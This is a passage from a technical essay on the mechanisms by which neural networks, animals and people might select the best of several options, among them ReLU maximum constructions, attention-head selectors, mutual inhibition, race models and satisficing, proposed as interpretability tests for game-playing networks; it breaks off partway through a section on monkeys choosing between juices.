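Feed-forward layers can compute a maximum exactly. Many of them use the *ReLU*, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For two scores a and b,

$$\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

If A has a score of 2.0 and B has 1.5, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 2.0. If B's score rises to 2.5, the ReLU returns 0.5 and the result is 2.5.

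*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of algorithms written directly into transformer weights, uses three units to compute the larger of two scores, a and b. Two of them, ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), only pass a through. The third, ReLU(b − a), compares the scores. It is zero unless b is larger than a, and then it equals the difference. A unit that computed ReLU(1.8 − a) would compare a with a fixed threshold, regardless of b.

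To identify the winner, the layer needs a signal that jumps from 0 to 1 when B's score overtakes A's. A feed-forward layer can only approximate this jump, because its output changes continuously. *The Transformer Cookbook* uses two ReLU units whose combined output is 0 when B is tied or behind, rises in proportion to B's lead, and stays at 1 once the lead reaches a chosen margin. If the margin is 0.1 and B leads by 0.05, the signal is 0.5, so near-ties are ambiguous here too. Another feed-forward layer can use the signal to pass on either A's identity or B's.

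A network can find the largest of more than two scores by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. One hidden layer computes the maximum of each pair, the next compares those maxima, and so on until one remains. For n scores this takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, which is 2 for four scores, 5 for 30 and 6 for 64. Each transformer layer has one feed-forward layer, so a tournament among 64 scores would need at least six transformer layers.

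Mathematicians had conjectured that no ReLU network could compute the maximum exactly with fewer hidden layers than a tournament of pairwise comparisons uses. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) disproved this, and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Ruess et al., 2026) improved the result considerably. The table shows how many numbers each construction can handle.

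| Hidden layers | Tournament | *Better Neural Network Expressivity* | Ruess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

In the construction for up to 12 numbers, the first hidden layer computes the maxima of pairs. The second layer compares sums of these maxima. The output adds up many such comparisons, with positive and negative coefficients that cancel everything except the overall maximum. Ruess and colleagues found the coefficients by computer. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a version for six numbers that a person can check by hand, with 17 units in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second.

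Nobody has found a function of this kind that needs more than two hidden layers, and Ruess and colleagues conjecture that none exists. But very shallow networks may need to be large. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that the number of units has to grow faster than n at depths below roughly log₂(log₂ n).

A trained network may find the largest score without running a tournament, in which the winners of early comparisons are compared in later rounds. In the two-layer construction, no unit holds the winner of an intermediate comparison. A trained network has even more freedom, because it only has to be approximately right on the inputs it receives, and a single wide hidden layer can approximate the maximum to any desired accuracy over a limited range.

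### A trained transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

These constructions show what a transformer could do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined what small transformers learned when trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

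The head produces its output at the last of the four positions, so its attention scores depend on the last number, which supplies the query, and the number it attends to, which supplies the key. Multiplying out the learned matrices gives a 64-by-64 table with a score for each pair. Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split this table into simple patterns ranked by strength. In the strongest pattern, which was about 620 times as strong as the next, the score rises steadily with the number attended to, and the last number makes almost no difference. Each increase of 1 in the number attended to adds about 1.24 to the attention score, which multiplies the weight by about 3.4.

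The head uses its value vectors to copy the number it attends to, raising that number's logit above the others by about 22 on average. This copying fails for some of the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but they are almost never the largest of the four. Information about the order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set its contribution to the attention scores to zero, the average accuracy was 99.93%.

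The head often gives much of its attention to numbers other than the largest. By the lead formula, the largest number gets 99% of the weight only if it exceeds three tied rivals by at least 5. If the numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the head gives 40 only about 53% of its weight, and the three 39s share the rest. If the head copies both numbers equally strongly, the logit for 40 still ends up about 1.5 above the logit for 39. The learned head has then done part of the selection, and the argmax at the output, which is a fixed formula, completes it by picking 40.

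Gross and colleagues then used their explanation to prove minimum accuracies for the trained networks. Their proofs assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy. A proof that uses the division into attention scores and copying needs about four million times less computation and guarantees 95.3% on average. A shorter proof, which keeps only the strongest pattern in the table of attention scores and bounds the effect of the rest, guarantees 67.5%. This guarantee is far below the networks' actual accuracy because the proof adds up many small errors in the worst possible way. In the shorter proofs, the guarantees tended to be better for networks whose tables were closer to a single pattern, which supports the explanation.

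These networks compare the four numbers explicitly. Each number has its own attention score, the head's output depends on the differences between these scores, and the answer depends on that output. But the task is unusually easy to analyse, because each number is both an option and that option's value. A chess network would first have to work out how good each move is, and its head would have to return the move rather than its value.

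### What a selector should look like in a larger network

If an attention head in a larger network selects the best option, a single direction should dominate its query-key matrix, as in the networks Gross and colleagues studied. The keys of all the options, including the rejected ones, should vary along that direction with how good each option is, regardless of what makes it good.

The attention pattern should follow a precise rule. For any two options, the softmax gives

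$$\ln\frac{w_A}{w_B} = s_A - s_B$$

If one plots the logarithm of the ratio of two options' attention weights against the difference between their scores, the points should lie near a straight line. The slope is the constant that multiplies the scores, and it shows how close two scores can be before the head blends the options. The highest weight need not be near 100%, since later layers or the output can finish the selection.

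The value vectors should contain the move's identity as well as its score, and the attention head's output matrix should pass that identity on to the policy head.

A head that attends to the chosen move may not have selected it. An earlier layer may have selected A and marked its position, so that this head only retrieves the marked move. The head's query-key scores would then be high for A and about equally low for B and C, even if B is nearly as good as A and C is terrible. Comparing the scores of the rejected options is also a useful check on heads that attend to the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

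Researchers can test whether the head selects between the options by raising only B's option score in the keys. Attention weight should move from A to B along the predicted curve, and the network should switch to B. They can then repeat the change while holding the attention weights at their original values. If the score acts through this head's attention, the network should stay with A. The earlier test of raising all the scores equally is less useful because the softmax cancels an equal rise in any head, whatever the scores mean.

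That last test is more informative in a feed-forward layer. A unit that compares A with B should have input weights of about equal size and opposite sign for the two option scores, so that equal increases in both scores cancel out. It should be inactive while one option is ahead and respond in proportion to the other's lead once the order reverses. With many options, the comparison may be spread over many such units, and a recurrent network could also spread it over several time steps.

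## How a recurrent network can pick a winner by mutual inhibition

A recurrent network repeats its computation, so it can compare scores gradually. In *mutual inhibition*, the units that hold the scores of different options reduce each other's activity. The unit with the highest score loses the least activity, and after enough steps it may be the only one still active. This process is called *winner-take-all*.

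### Two units that subtract from each other

Suppose two units start with activity equal to the scores of their moves, 1.0 for move A and 0.9 for move B. At each step, each unit's activity falls by half of the other's, but never below zero.

| Step | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

In the first step A loses 0.45 and B loses 0.50, so A's lead grows. Until B reaches zero, each step multiplies the difference between them by 1.5 and halves their sum. After step 3 nothing changes, because B no longer inhibits A and A keeps B at zero.

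Close scores take longer to separate. The ratio of the difference between the two scores to their sum triples at each step, and B reaches zero once that ratio would reach 1. Scores of 1.0 and 0.9 therefore take three steps, 1.0 and 0.99 take five, and 1.0 and 0.999 take seven.

The final activities show which move won, but they are poor records of the scores. A ends at 0.29 here but would have ended at 0.75 if B had started at 0.5. B's score disappears. A researcher who probed the network only after step 3 would find no score for the rejected move and might wrongly conclude that the network never had one.

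Inhibition can also be too strong. If each unit subtracted 1.2 times the other's activity, both would drop to zero in the first step. With 30 moves of similar value, each unit receives inhibition from 29 others, so they would all drop to zero if each subtracted more than about 3% of each rival's activity.

### Inhibition against decay

In this example the units receive their scores once, at the start. Usher and McClelland's *leaky competing accumulator*, which they introduced in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001) to explain quick perceptual decisions, receives input throughout. An *accumulator* is a unit that adds up its input over time, and a leaky one gradually loses what it has stored. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analyse a simplified version with two options. Without noise, its equations are

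$$\frac{dy_A}{dt} = I_A - k\,y_A - w\,y_B, \qquad \frac{dy_B}{dt} = I_B - k\,y_B - w\,y_A$$

where y is a unit's activity, I its input, k the rate of decay and w the strength of inhibition. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{d(y_A - y_B)}{dt} = (w - k)(y_A - y_B) + (I_A - I_B)$$

If inhibition is stronger than decay, w − k is positive and any difference between the units amplifies itself. If the two are equal, the network adds up the difference between the inputs over time. If decay is stronger, the difference between the units levels off. The table shows the results for inputs of 1.0 to A and 0.9 to B when both units start at zero.

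| Decay, k | Inhibition, w | Difference at time 2 | Inputs with most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | Late ones |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | All equally |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.64 | Early ones |

The last column matters when the evidence changes during the decision. *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice* (Bogacz, Usher and colleagues, 2012) reports that Usher and McClelland varied the timing of the evidence they showed people. Some relied more on early evidence, some relied more on late evidence, and some weighted both evenly.

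Strong inhibition can also lock in a choice. If activity cannot fall below zero, B in the bottom row reaches zero at about time 2.3, and A then rises towards 2.0. At that level, A inhibits B with a strength of 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0, so B stays at zero unless its input exceeds 3.0. Raising B's input from 0.9 to 1.2 at the start would make B win, but raising it to 2.5 after A has settled would leave A the winner. An experimenter who raised the rejected option's score too late could therefore fail to detect that the network compares the options.

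The floor at zero helps when there are many options. Without it, inhibition pushes the activity of options with little support below zero. Subtracting a negative activity is the same as adding a positive one, so these options start to excite the others, including the runner-up. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues simulated a choice among ten directions of motion and found that the floor cut decision time by about a quarter at a 10% error rate.

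### Ties, noise and bias

Two units that start at exactly 1.0 both fall to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, so neither wins. Noise can break such a tie. *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002) demonstrated this in a simulated network of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses. The model reproduces a task in which monkeys report the main direction of a cloud of moving dots, and the simulated activity resembles recordings from the monkeys' brains.

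Wang's network has two groups of neurons, one for each direction. The neurons in each group excite one another, and both groups excite a shared pool of neurons that inhibits them both. The group that gets ahead excites itself enough to withstand this inhibition, while the other is suppressed, so one ends up firing at about 20 pulses per second and the other at about 3. This state is an *attractor*, meaning that the network moves towards it and stays there, even after the dots disappear. The winner's final rate is about the same for strong and weak evidence, so it indicates the network's choice but not the strength of the evidence.

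When the dots had no main direction, the network chose each side in about half of 1,000 trials. The choices were still evenly split when Wang removed all the noise from the stimulus, because random background activity was enough to break the tie. Weakening the connections within group B by 1%, 2%, 4% and 5% raised A's share of the choices to 53%, 62%, 70% and 74%. A network with such a built-in bias still compares the two scores, but B's score may have to exceed A's by some margin before the network switches to B.

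Wang also switched weak evidence from favoring A to favoring B during a trial. Without a reversal, the network chose A 72% of the time. A reversal at the start cut this to 28%, but one after about 700 milliseconds had no effect. By then, only much stronger evidence for B could overturn the choice, and the change took several seconds.

Noise can also break a tie without any comparison of scores. *Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks* (2016) analyses circuits whose units are either on or off. While several units are on, strong inhibition makes each of them drop out with a probability of one half. Once only one remains, the inhibition weakens and the unit keeps itself on. *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) proves that with n competitors and about log₂ n inhibitory units, the typical time to find a winner doesn't grow with n. But these circuits pick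 the winner by chance from the active units, so a unit that silences the rest didn't necessarily have the highest score.

### Speed and accuracy

A noisy network decides more accurately if it gathers evidence for longer. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues show that when inhibition and decay are equal and both are strong, mutual inhibition closely approximates the *drift diffusion model*. This model keeps a running total of the difference in evidence and decides when the total reaches +z or −z. If the total grows at an average rate a and the noise has strength c, then

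$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2az/c^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{z}{a}\tanh\!\left(\frac{az}{c^2}\right)$$

With a and c both equal to 1, a threshold of 1 gives 12% errors and a mean time of 0.76. Doubling the threshold cuts the errors to 1.8% but raises the mean time to 1.93. No other procedure is faster on average at the same accuracy.

The strength of the connections also affects the trade-off between speed and accuracy. When Wang made the connections within each group slightly stronger, the network took about half as long to settle on a choice, but its accuracy on weak evidence fell from 72% to 60%. When he made them much weaker, it could no longer make a clear choice on weak evidence.

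Most trained game-playing networks have no internal noise and run for a fixed number of steps per move, so the number of steps mainly determines how far apart two scores must be for the network to separate them.

### What winner-take-all can compute

Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, studied how hard it is to find the largest of n numbers with *threshold gates*, units that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. He proved that a one-way circuit of such gates needs at least

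$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n$$

of them when n is 3 or more, which is 10 gates for 4 numbers and 465 for 30. The first term is the number of pairs. For every pair, the circuit must have a gate that receives those two numbers, and no others, directly from the input. When A and B are almost tied for first place, some gate has to respond to which of the two is larger. A circuit of threshold gates that always finds the largest number therefore can't avoid comparing pairs.

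Recurrence lets a circuit reuse its gates but doesn't reduce the number of gate operations needed. A recurrent circuit with 30 gates that runs for t steps is equivalent to a one-way circuit with 30t gates, so it would need at least 16 steps to find the largest of 30 numbers. This limit doesn't apply to units with graded activities, such as accumulators or ReLU units, because their outputs can contain much more information than a 0 or a 1.

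Maass also showed that winner-take-all can do much more than choose between options. A single gate that marks the k largest of several weighted sums can compute the same function as any two-layer threshold circuit with one output, except for inputs that fall exactly on certain boundaries. The method turns each threshold condition into a comparison with a reference sum, so the rank of that sum gives the number of conditions that hold. A circuit whose only nonlinear step is a graded version of this gate can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range.

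A chess network could therefore use mutual inhibition to compute whether a king is safe, without comparing any moves. To show that the inhibition selects a move, researchers also have to show that the competing units represent the moves' option scores.

### Races between independent accumulators

In a *race* model, each option has its own accumulator, the accumulators don't affect each other, and the option whose accumulator reaches a threshold first wins. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, describe a race model that leaves out competition, decay and random variation during a decision.

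Suppose the threshold is 10 and A, B and C receive constant inputs of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3. A reaches the threshold after 5 time units, B after 6.7 and C after 33. If B's input rises to 2.5, B reaches it after 4 and wins. If B's input rises only to 1.9, A still wins, after the same 5 time units.

A race can select the largest score without inhibition between accumulators, as long as they start at the same value and noise doesn't change the order in which they finish. Whether this counts as an explicit comparison depends on whether a learned component or a programmer's code identifies which one finishes first.

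### Telling a race from inhibition

The final choice often doesn't show whether the mechanism is a race or mutual inhibition, because raising B's score far enough makes B win in both. A better test is to raise B's score while keeping it below A's, and measure the effect on A.

*Disentangling Decision Models* (Teodorescu and Usher, 2013) applied this idea to human decisions. It compares a race model to two runners who can't affect each other. Replacing the slower runner with a better one can't make the average winning time longer, and may shorten it, because the better runner sometimes wins when the favourite runs slowly. If the runners can pull on each other's shirts, a better rival holds the favourite back. The paper's three experiments, together with simulations, supported competition, probably between the accumulated totals rather than the inputs.

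Tests of mutual inhibition need carefully chosen stimuli. If people judge whether a single line is closer to vertical or horizontal, more evidence for one answer is automatically less evidence for the other, even if the brain processes the two independently. Chess positions have the same problem, because changing the position to make move B better often makes move A worse. Researchers can avoid this by changing B's activation inside the network instead of changing the position.

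They can also distinguish more mechanisms by changing B's input and its stored activity separately. In *feedforward inhibition*, each accumulator adds up its own input minus its rivals' average input. In another variant, the accumulators are independent, but a decision occurs only once the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a set margin. The table shows the effect on A when B rises but stays behind.

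| Mechanism | Raise B's input | Raise B's stored activity |
|---|---|---|
| Race to a threshold | No change in A | No change in A |
| Race to a set lead | No change in A, but a later choice | No change in A, but a later choice |
| Feedforward inhibition | A grows more slowly | No change in A |
| Mutual inhibition | A grows more slowly | A grows more slowly |

If A slows down, researchers still need to find the route from B to A. B may not connect directly to A, since inhibition in Wang's network passes through a shared pool. Researchers could check this by raising B while holding the pool at its original activity, as they would hold the attention weights fixed in a transformer. Raising an unrelated unit by the same amount would also show whether A responds to B in particular or to any extra activity.

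Several units may also represent one option together. In *Learning winner-take-all competition between groups of neurons in lateral inhibitory networks*, Xie, Hahnloser and Seung show how to arrange inhibition so that whole groups compete, even if the groups share units. Changing one unit in such a group might have little effect, so the test should change the whole group.

### How a convolutional LSTM could do it

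A *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that uses learned gates to control what it stores. The convolutional version keeps several channels of memory for each square of a board. It updates every square with the same weights, using information from that square and its neighbours. For a memory value c that belongs to option A, one update is

$$c_A \leftarrow f_A\,c_A + i_A\,g_A, \qquad h_A = o_A \tanh(c_A)$$

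The *forget gate* f sets how much of the old value remains, the *input gate* i sets how much new content g enters, and the *output gate* o sets how much of the memory other units receive as h. The gates lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at each update from its input and its previous outputs. The new content g is the tanh of a separate weighted sum of the same input and outputs. The tanh function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1.

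Suppose B's output enters A's new content with a weight of −w. If the input and output gates are fully open and the activities are small, the update becomes approximately

$$c_A \leftarrow f\,c_A + I_A - w\,c_B$$

This is a step-by-step version of the leaky competing accumulator, with a decay of 1 − f. If B has the matching update, the difference between the two grows whenever the inhibition strength w is greater than 1 − f. With a forget gate of 0.9, any inhibition stronger than 0.1 is enough.

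A unit can also suppress a rival through the rival's gates. If B's output lowers A's forget gate from 0.9 to 0.2, the next update erases 80% of A's stored value instead of 10%. Researchers looking for inhibition therefore need to examine the weights into the gates as well as those into the new content.

The values in an LSTM's memory can be negative, so a losing option's activity can fall below zero and, through the same inhibitory weight, excite the winner. The tanh limits this effect by keeping each output between −1 and 1. A researcher who looked only for positive activity could miss a suppressed option, because its value may be strongly negative.

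Closer scores take more updates to separate. With the weights of the first example, the three updates per move in Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network would be just enough to separate scores of 1.0 and 0.9, but not 1.0 and 0.99. The competition could continue during the next move, since the network's memory carries over.

Distance on the board can add further delay. Two moves from the same square can inhibit each other in one update if their scores are in different channels at that square. But if each update reaches only adjacent squares, signals between routes several squares apart take several updates. Taufeeque and colleagues found inhibition between competing paths in their trained network.

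## Choosing without comparing: satisficing and sequential search

Attention, feed-forward layers and mutual inhibition can all pick out the best of several options. A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, so it needs no such mechanism, and it can still choose reasonably well.

### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that the chooser sets an *aspiration level*, which separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, then examines the alternatives in turn and takes the first satisfactory one. In 1956 he used the word "satisfice" for this. The procedure is simpler than the one economic theory assumed in the 1950s, in which people know how good every alternative is and take the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complex choices.

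One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before the next arrives, the seller will accept an offer of $16,000, even if someone would have offered $25,000 a week later.

Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 6, 8 and 9, and the aspiration level is 7. A satisficer that meets them in that order rejects A and takes B. In the reverse order, it takes C immediately. A maximizer, which takes the option with the highest score, chooses C in both cases. If A's score rises to 7, a satisficer that starts with A takes it, even though A still has the lowest score. If C's score rises to 100 instead, the same satisficer still takes B.

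Satisficing needs very little information about each option. Simon's chess player only has to recognise whether a line of play leads to a clearly won position, because he is looking for a good move rather than the best one. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations, although eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal ones. A satisficing network might store only "good enough" or "not good enough" for each move. A probe trained to read exact winning chances would then do poorly, even though the network evaluates its moves.

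Satisficing also works when an option has several qualities with no common scale. A person can require a certain salary and climate without deciding how much salary a sunny day is worth. A maximizer has to make that tradeoff because it needs to rank every pair of jobs.

### What the chooser has to remember

With a fixed threshold, the chooser needs to remember nothing about the options it has rejected. The same is true if the threshold falls on a fixed schedule. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, describes a game in which a player draws random numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, and receives the last number drawn. The player should stop if the current number is higher than the average result of playing on. If that average is $E_m$ with m draws left, then

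$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_{m+1} = \frac{1 + E_m^2}{2}$$

This gives 0.5 with one draw left, 0.625 with two and 0.695 with three. In a game of four draws, the player accepts the first number if it is above 0.695, the second if it is above 0.625, the third if it is above 0.5, and the fourth whatever it is. A player who draws 0.60, 0.58 and 0.52 rejects the first two and keeps the third, even though it is the lowest. The rule still averages 0.74 per game, not far below the 0.80 a player would average by seeing all four numbers and taking the largest.

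Simon's aspiration level is less regular. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. His house seller might start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Rejected offers can then affect the final choice, but only by changing the aspiration level. If several good offers have raised it from 7 to 8.5, an offer that scores 8 is no longer enough, even if the chooser has forgotten the earlier offers.

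The *secretary problem* does require a memory of past options. An employer interviews n applicants in random order, can't return to anyone already rejected, and wants only the very best. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far but has no absolute measure of their quality. The best rule is to pass over a certain fraction, x, and then take the next applicant who is better than all the earlier ones. For large n, the chance of getting the best applicant is

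$$-x \ln x$$

which is highest when x is about 0.37, where the chance of success is also about 37%. With only three applicants, the employer should pass over the first and take the next one who is better. If their scores are 6, 8 and 9, in that order, the employer hires the 8. In the reverse order nobody beats the first applicant, so the employer ends up with the 6. The rule finds the best applicant in three of the six possible orders.

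This rule compares each new applicant with the best so far, but its choice depends on the order in which applicants arrive. A system whose choices depend on order may therefore still be comparing options.

### When inspecting an option is costly

Examining every option can cost more than it gains. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, represents the options as closed boxes. Each has a known opening cost and known odds for the reward inside, and the chooser can stop at any time and keep the best reward found. Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, z. This is the reward at which a chooser who already had it would be indifferent between stopping and opening this one box. If opening takes no time, z is the solution of

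$$c = \int_z^\infty (x - z)\, dF(x)$$

where c is the cost and F the probability distribution of the reward x. The right-hand side is the average improvement over z from opening the box.

The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If all the boxes have the same cost and the same odds, this becomes a fixed threshold. For example, suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Three in ten rewards exceed 7, and they do so by 1.5 on average, so opening another box improves on a reward of 7 by an average of 0.45. A threshold of 7 is therefore optimal if opening a box costs 0.45. If it costs 1.25, the optimal threshold is 5. Satisficing can thus be the best policy, and training could favour it in a network that uses time or computation to evaluate each additional option.

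When the boxes differ, the chooser has to remember the best reward so far and the reservation prices of the closed boxes. Weitzman's example is a firm that can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. The firm should still develop the second first, because its reservation price is higher, at about 58.0 compared with 55.8. If the second technology succeeds, the firm can stop without developing the first.

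A reservation price therefore measures how useful it is to examine an option soon, which can differ from the option's expected value. Processing one move before the others doesn't by itself show that a network assigns that move the highest value.

### Accepting or rejecting food

An animal looking for food often meets one item at a time and must either take it or keep searching. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* describes the usual model in optimal diet theory, in which the animal accepts an item only if the item's energy divided by its handling time is at least the animal's long-term average rate of energy intake.

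Suppose a large crab gives a bird 10 units of energy and takes 2 seconds to eat, while a small one gives 6 units and takes 3 seconds. Eating a small crab therefore yields 2 units per second. If the bird needs 10 seconds on average to find a large crab, eating only large ones yields 10 units every 12 seconds, or 0.83 per second, so it should also take small ones. If it finds a large crab every 2 seconds, it gets 2.5 units per second and should ignore the small ones. This decision does not depend on how common small crabs are. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* also lists this prediction.

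The bird needs to remember only an average, which reflects how good the alternatives usually are rather than the score of any particular rejected option, so it makes no explicit comparison between options. But if there were only one alternative and the threshold equalled its current score, accepting or rejecting an option would be the same as comparing it with that alternative.

Hayden, in *Economic choice*, suggests that animals treat even a choice between two items shown together as alternating decisions to accept or reject each one. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, also argue against a comparison at the moment of choice, but propose a race between independent responses. Starlings in their laboratory hesitated less before taking a better option, even when it was the only one present, and these hesitation times predicted which option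 the birds would choose from a pair. The birds responded faster to pairs than to single options in several experiments, and two others showed no clear difference, whereas comparing the options should have taken extra time.

Some comparison may already have happened during learning. Starlings learned two signals that each brought food after 10 seconds, one in a setting where the alternative took 5 seconds and the other in a setting where the alternative took 20. Given a choice between the two, they preferred the one from the 20-second setting, where it had been the better option. Their pecking peaked at 10 seconds for both signals, so they had learned the delays correctly. The same could happen in a network trained by an actor-critic method, which can keep a preference from training without comparing options when it acts.

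### Mapping a situation directly to an action

A satisficer scores the options it examines, but a chess network that maps positions straight to moves scores none. If an undefended enemy queen directly raises the logit for capturing it, the circuit responsible will raise that logit even when the capture allows checkmate.

The output logits still rank the moves, but not necessarily by how good they are. Lowering A's score below the threshold makes a satisficer go on to another option, but a direct mapping has no such score. If an experimenter switches off the feature that triggers A, what the network does instead depends on which other features are active, not on whether B is good enough.

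### Does a satisficer search?

Simon describes his procedure as a search for a satisfactory alternative, and there are good reasons to call it a search. His chess player proposes a move, works out the opponent's replies, rejects the move if one of them refutes it, and tries another. This involves representing positions, predicting the results of moves and testing them against a criterion. Similarly, a program that explores a maze and stops at the first exit is a standard example of a search algorithm, although it never ranks two routes. If search is defined this broadly, researchers who find no selector in a network can't conclude that the network doesn't search.

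Other definitions of search require ranking. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word for comparing several lines of play, and the list of ingredients from Taufeeque and colleagues includes a value function that decides between plans. A satisficer meets neither definition. One argument for the stricter definitions is that a weak threshold rejects very few options. If the aspiration level in the earlier example were 5, the chooser would accept whichever of A, B or C came first, so whatever determines their order would determine the choice. A network that nearly always proposes a good move first, and rarely rejects it, is very close to one that maps positions directly to moves.

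That argument seems right about weak thresholds, but it doesn't justify excluding all satisficers. How much the criterion matters depends on how often it rejects a candidate and whether the network then evaluates another, and researchers can measure both. A satisficer that regularly rejects its first few candidates is searching in a meaningful sense, even though it can't distinguish an option worth 8 from one worth 9. A satisficer can also learn the wrong criterion. An agent that learned to look for red objects when its designers wanted it to find doors has the same flaw whether it accepts the first red object or ranks several.

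Whether a network searches is therefore a separate question from whether it compares alternatives. A network that repeatedly tests alternatives against a criterion is searching, but only ranking them would show an explicit comparison.

### How to recognise a satisficer

Choices alone often don't distinguish satisficing from maximizing. Course slides from Columbia University show that a satisficer who always examines options in the same order makes the same choices as some maximizer. In the example with a threshold of 7, a chooser who always examines A, B and C in that order picks B whenever it is available and picks C over A. An observer who doesn't know the scores would conclude that the chooser ranks B first, C second and A last. If the order can change from one choice to the next, satisficing can explain any set of choices, because the chosen option may have come first.

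Researchers therefore need a record of what the chooser examined and when. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two predictions for such a record. The chosen option should be the last one examined, unless the chooser examined everything, and the chooser should be more likely to stop after seeing a better option.

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) gives a partial record of how people search. In the experiment, 76 students chose among 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written in words as a sum to work out. The students could change their selection at any time, and their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to keep the best amount found so far selected. In about 90% of the rounds they never switched to a lower amount. They tended to stop after reaching a certain value, from about $6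 to $16 depending on the number and difficulty of the sums. This threshold rule matched between 78% and 90% of their decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% for random stopping. About half of the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and these students missed the best amount more often when it was further down.

This is good evidence that a threshold ended the search, but the students were also comparing amounts. To switch only to higher ones, they had to check each new amount against the one they had already selected. A network could also combine a threshold with comparison, so evidence that it stops at a threshold doesn't rule out a selector.

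Order effects have the same weakness. *Order matters* (Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2020) models people who see options one after another as silently comparing each pair, with every comparison changing how much they like the options. In this model, order affects choices because people compare the options.

Changing scores inside a network can distinguish these cases better. The table shows what should happen if an experimenter improves an option the chooser hasn't reached, or raises the stored score of one it has already passed.

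| Rule | Improve an option not yet reached | Raise the stored score of a passed option |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or scheduled threshold | No effect if an earlier option is good enough | No effect |
| Secretary rule | No effect if the chooser stops earlier | May make the chooser reject a later option |
| Weitzman's rule | An effect only if the option looks more promising before inspection | May make the chooser stop and take the passed option |
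| Maximizer | Switches if the option becomes the best | Switches if the option becomes the best |

For example, if A, B and C score 6, 8 and 9, an experimenter could wait until the network has passed A and then raise A's stored score to 8.5. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 should still take B. A network that follows the secretary rule should reject B, because 8 no longer beats the best score so far, and take C.

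A satisficer's scores should also appear one option at a time. If it takes B, a probe should find A's score and then B's, but never C's. The network may use the same units for each score in turn, so a probe must account for which option the network is processing. Finding a score for the rejected option A meets the first condition for explicit comparison but not the second, because the choice of B depended only on A scoring below 7 and B scoring above it.

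Sequential satisficing is most likely in recurrent networks, which have time to consider options one after another, as when a Sokoban agent takes the path that connects first. A transformer processes all the moves in a position at once, so it may instead apply a fixed priority among them. For example, it could play A if A's score is at least 7, B if B's score is at least 7 and A's is not, and C otherwise. All three scores would be present at once, as in a maximizer. Raising C's score would still not affect the choice while A or B was good enough, and raising A's from 6 to 7 would make the network play A, even with B at 8 and C at 9.

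## Offer value and chosen value in the brain, and the tests they suggest for networks

An animal's choice, like a network's, doesn't show whether the rejected option had an internal value. Neuroscientists have recorded from monkeys' brains to find out, and their experiments are a useful model for studying networks. They found neurons that track the value of one particular option whether or not the monkey takes it, and others that track only the value of the option it takes. They have also disrupted the comparison between two options while apparently leaving both values intact.

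### Choosing between juices

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews an experiment by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. In the usual version of this task, two sets of coloured squares appear on a screen. The colour shows the type of juice and the number of squares shows the amount. The monkey chooses by moving its eyes to a target, and then receives the juice. The amounts and the side each juice appears on change unpredictably from trial to trial.

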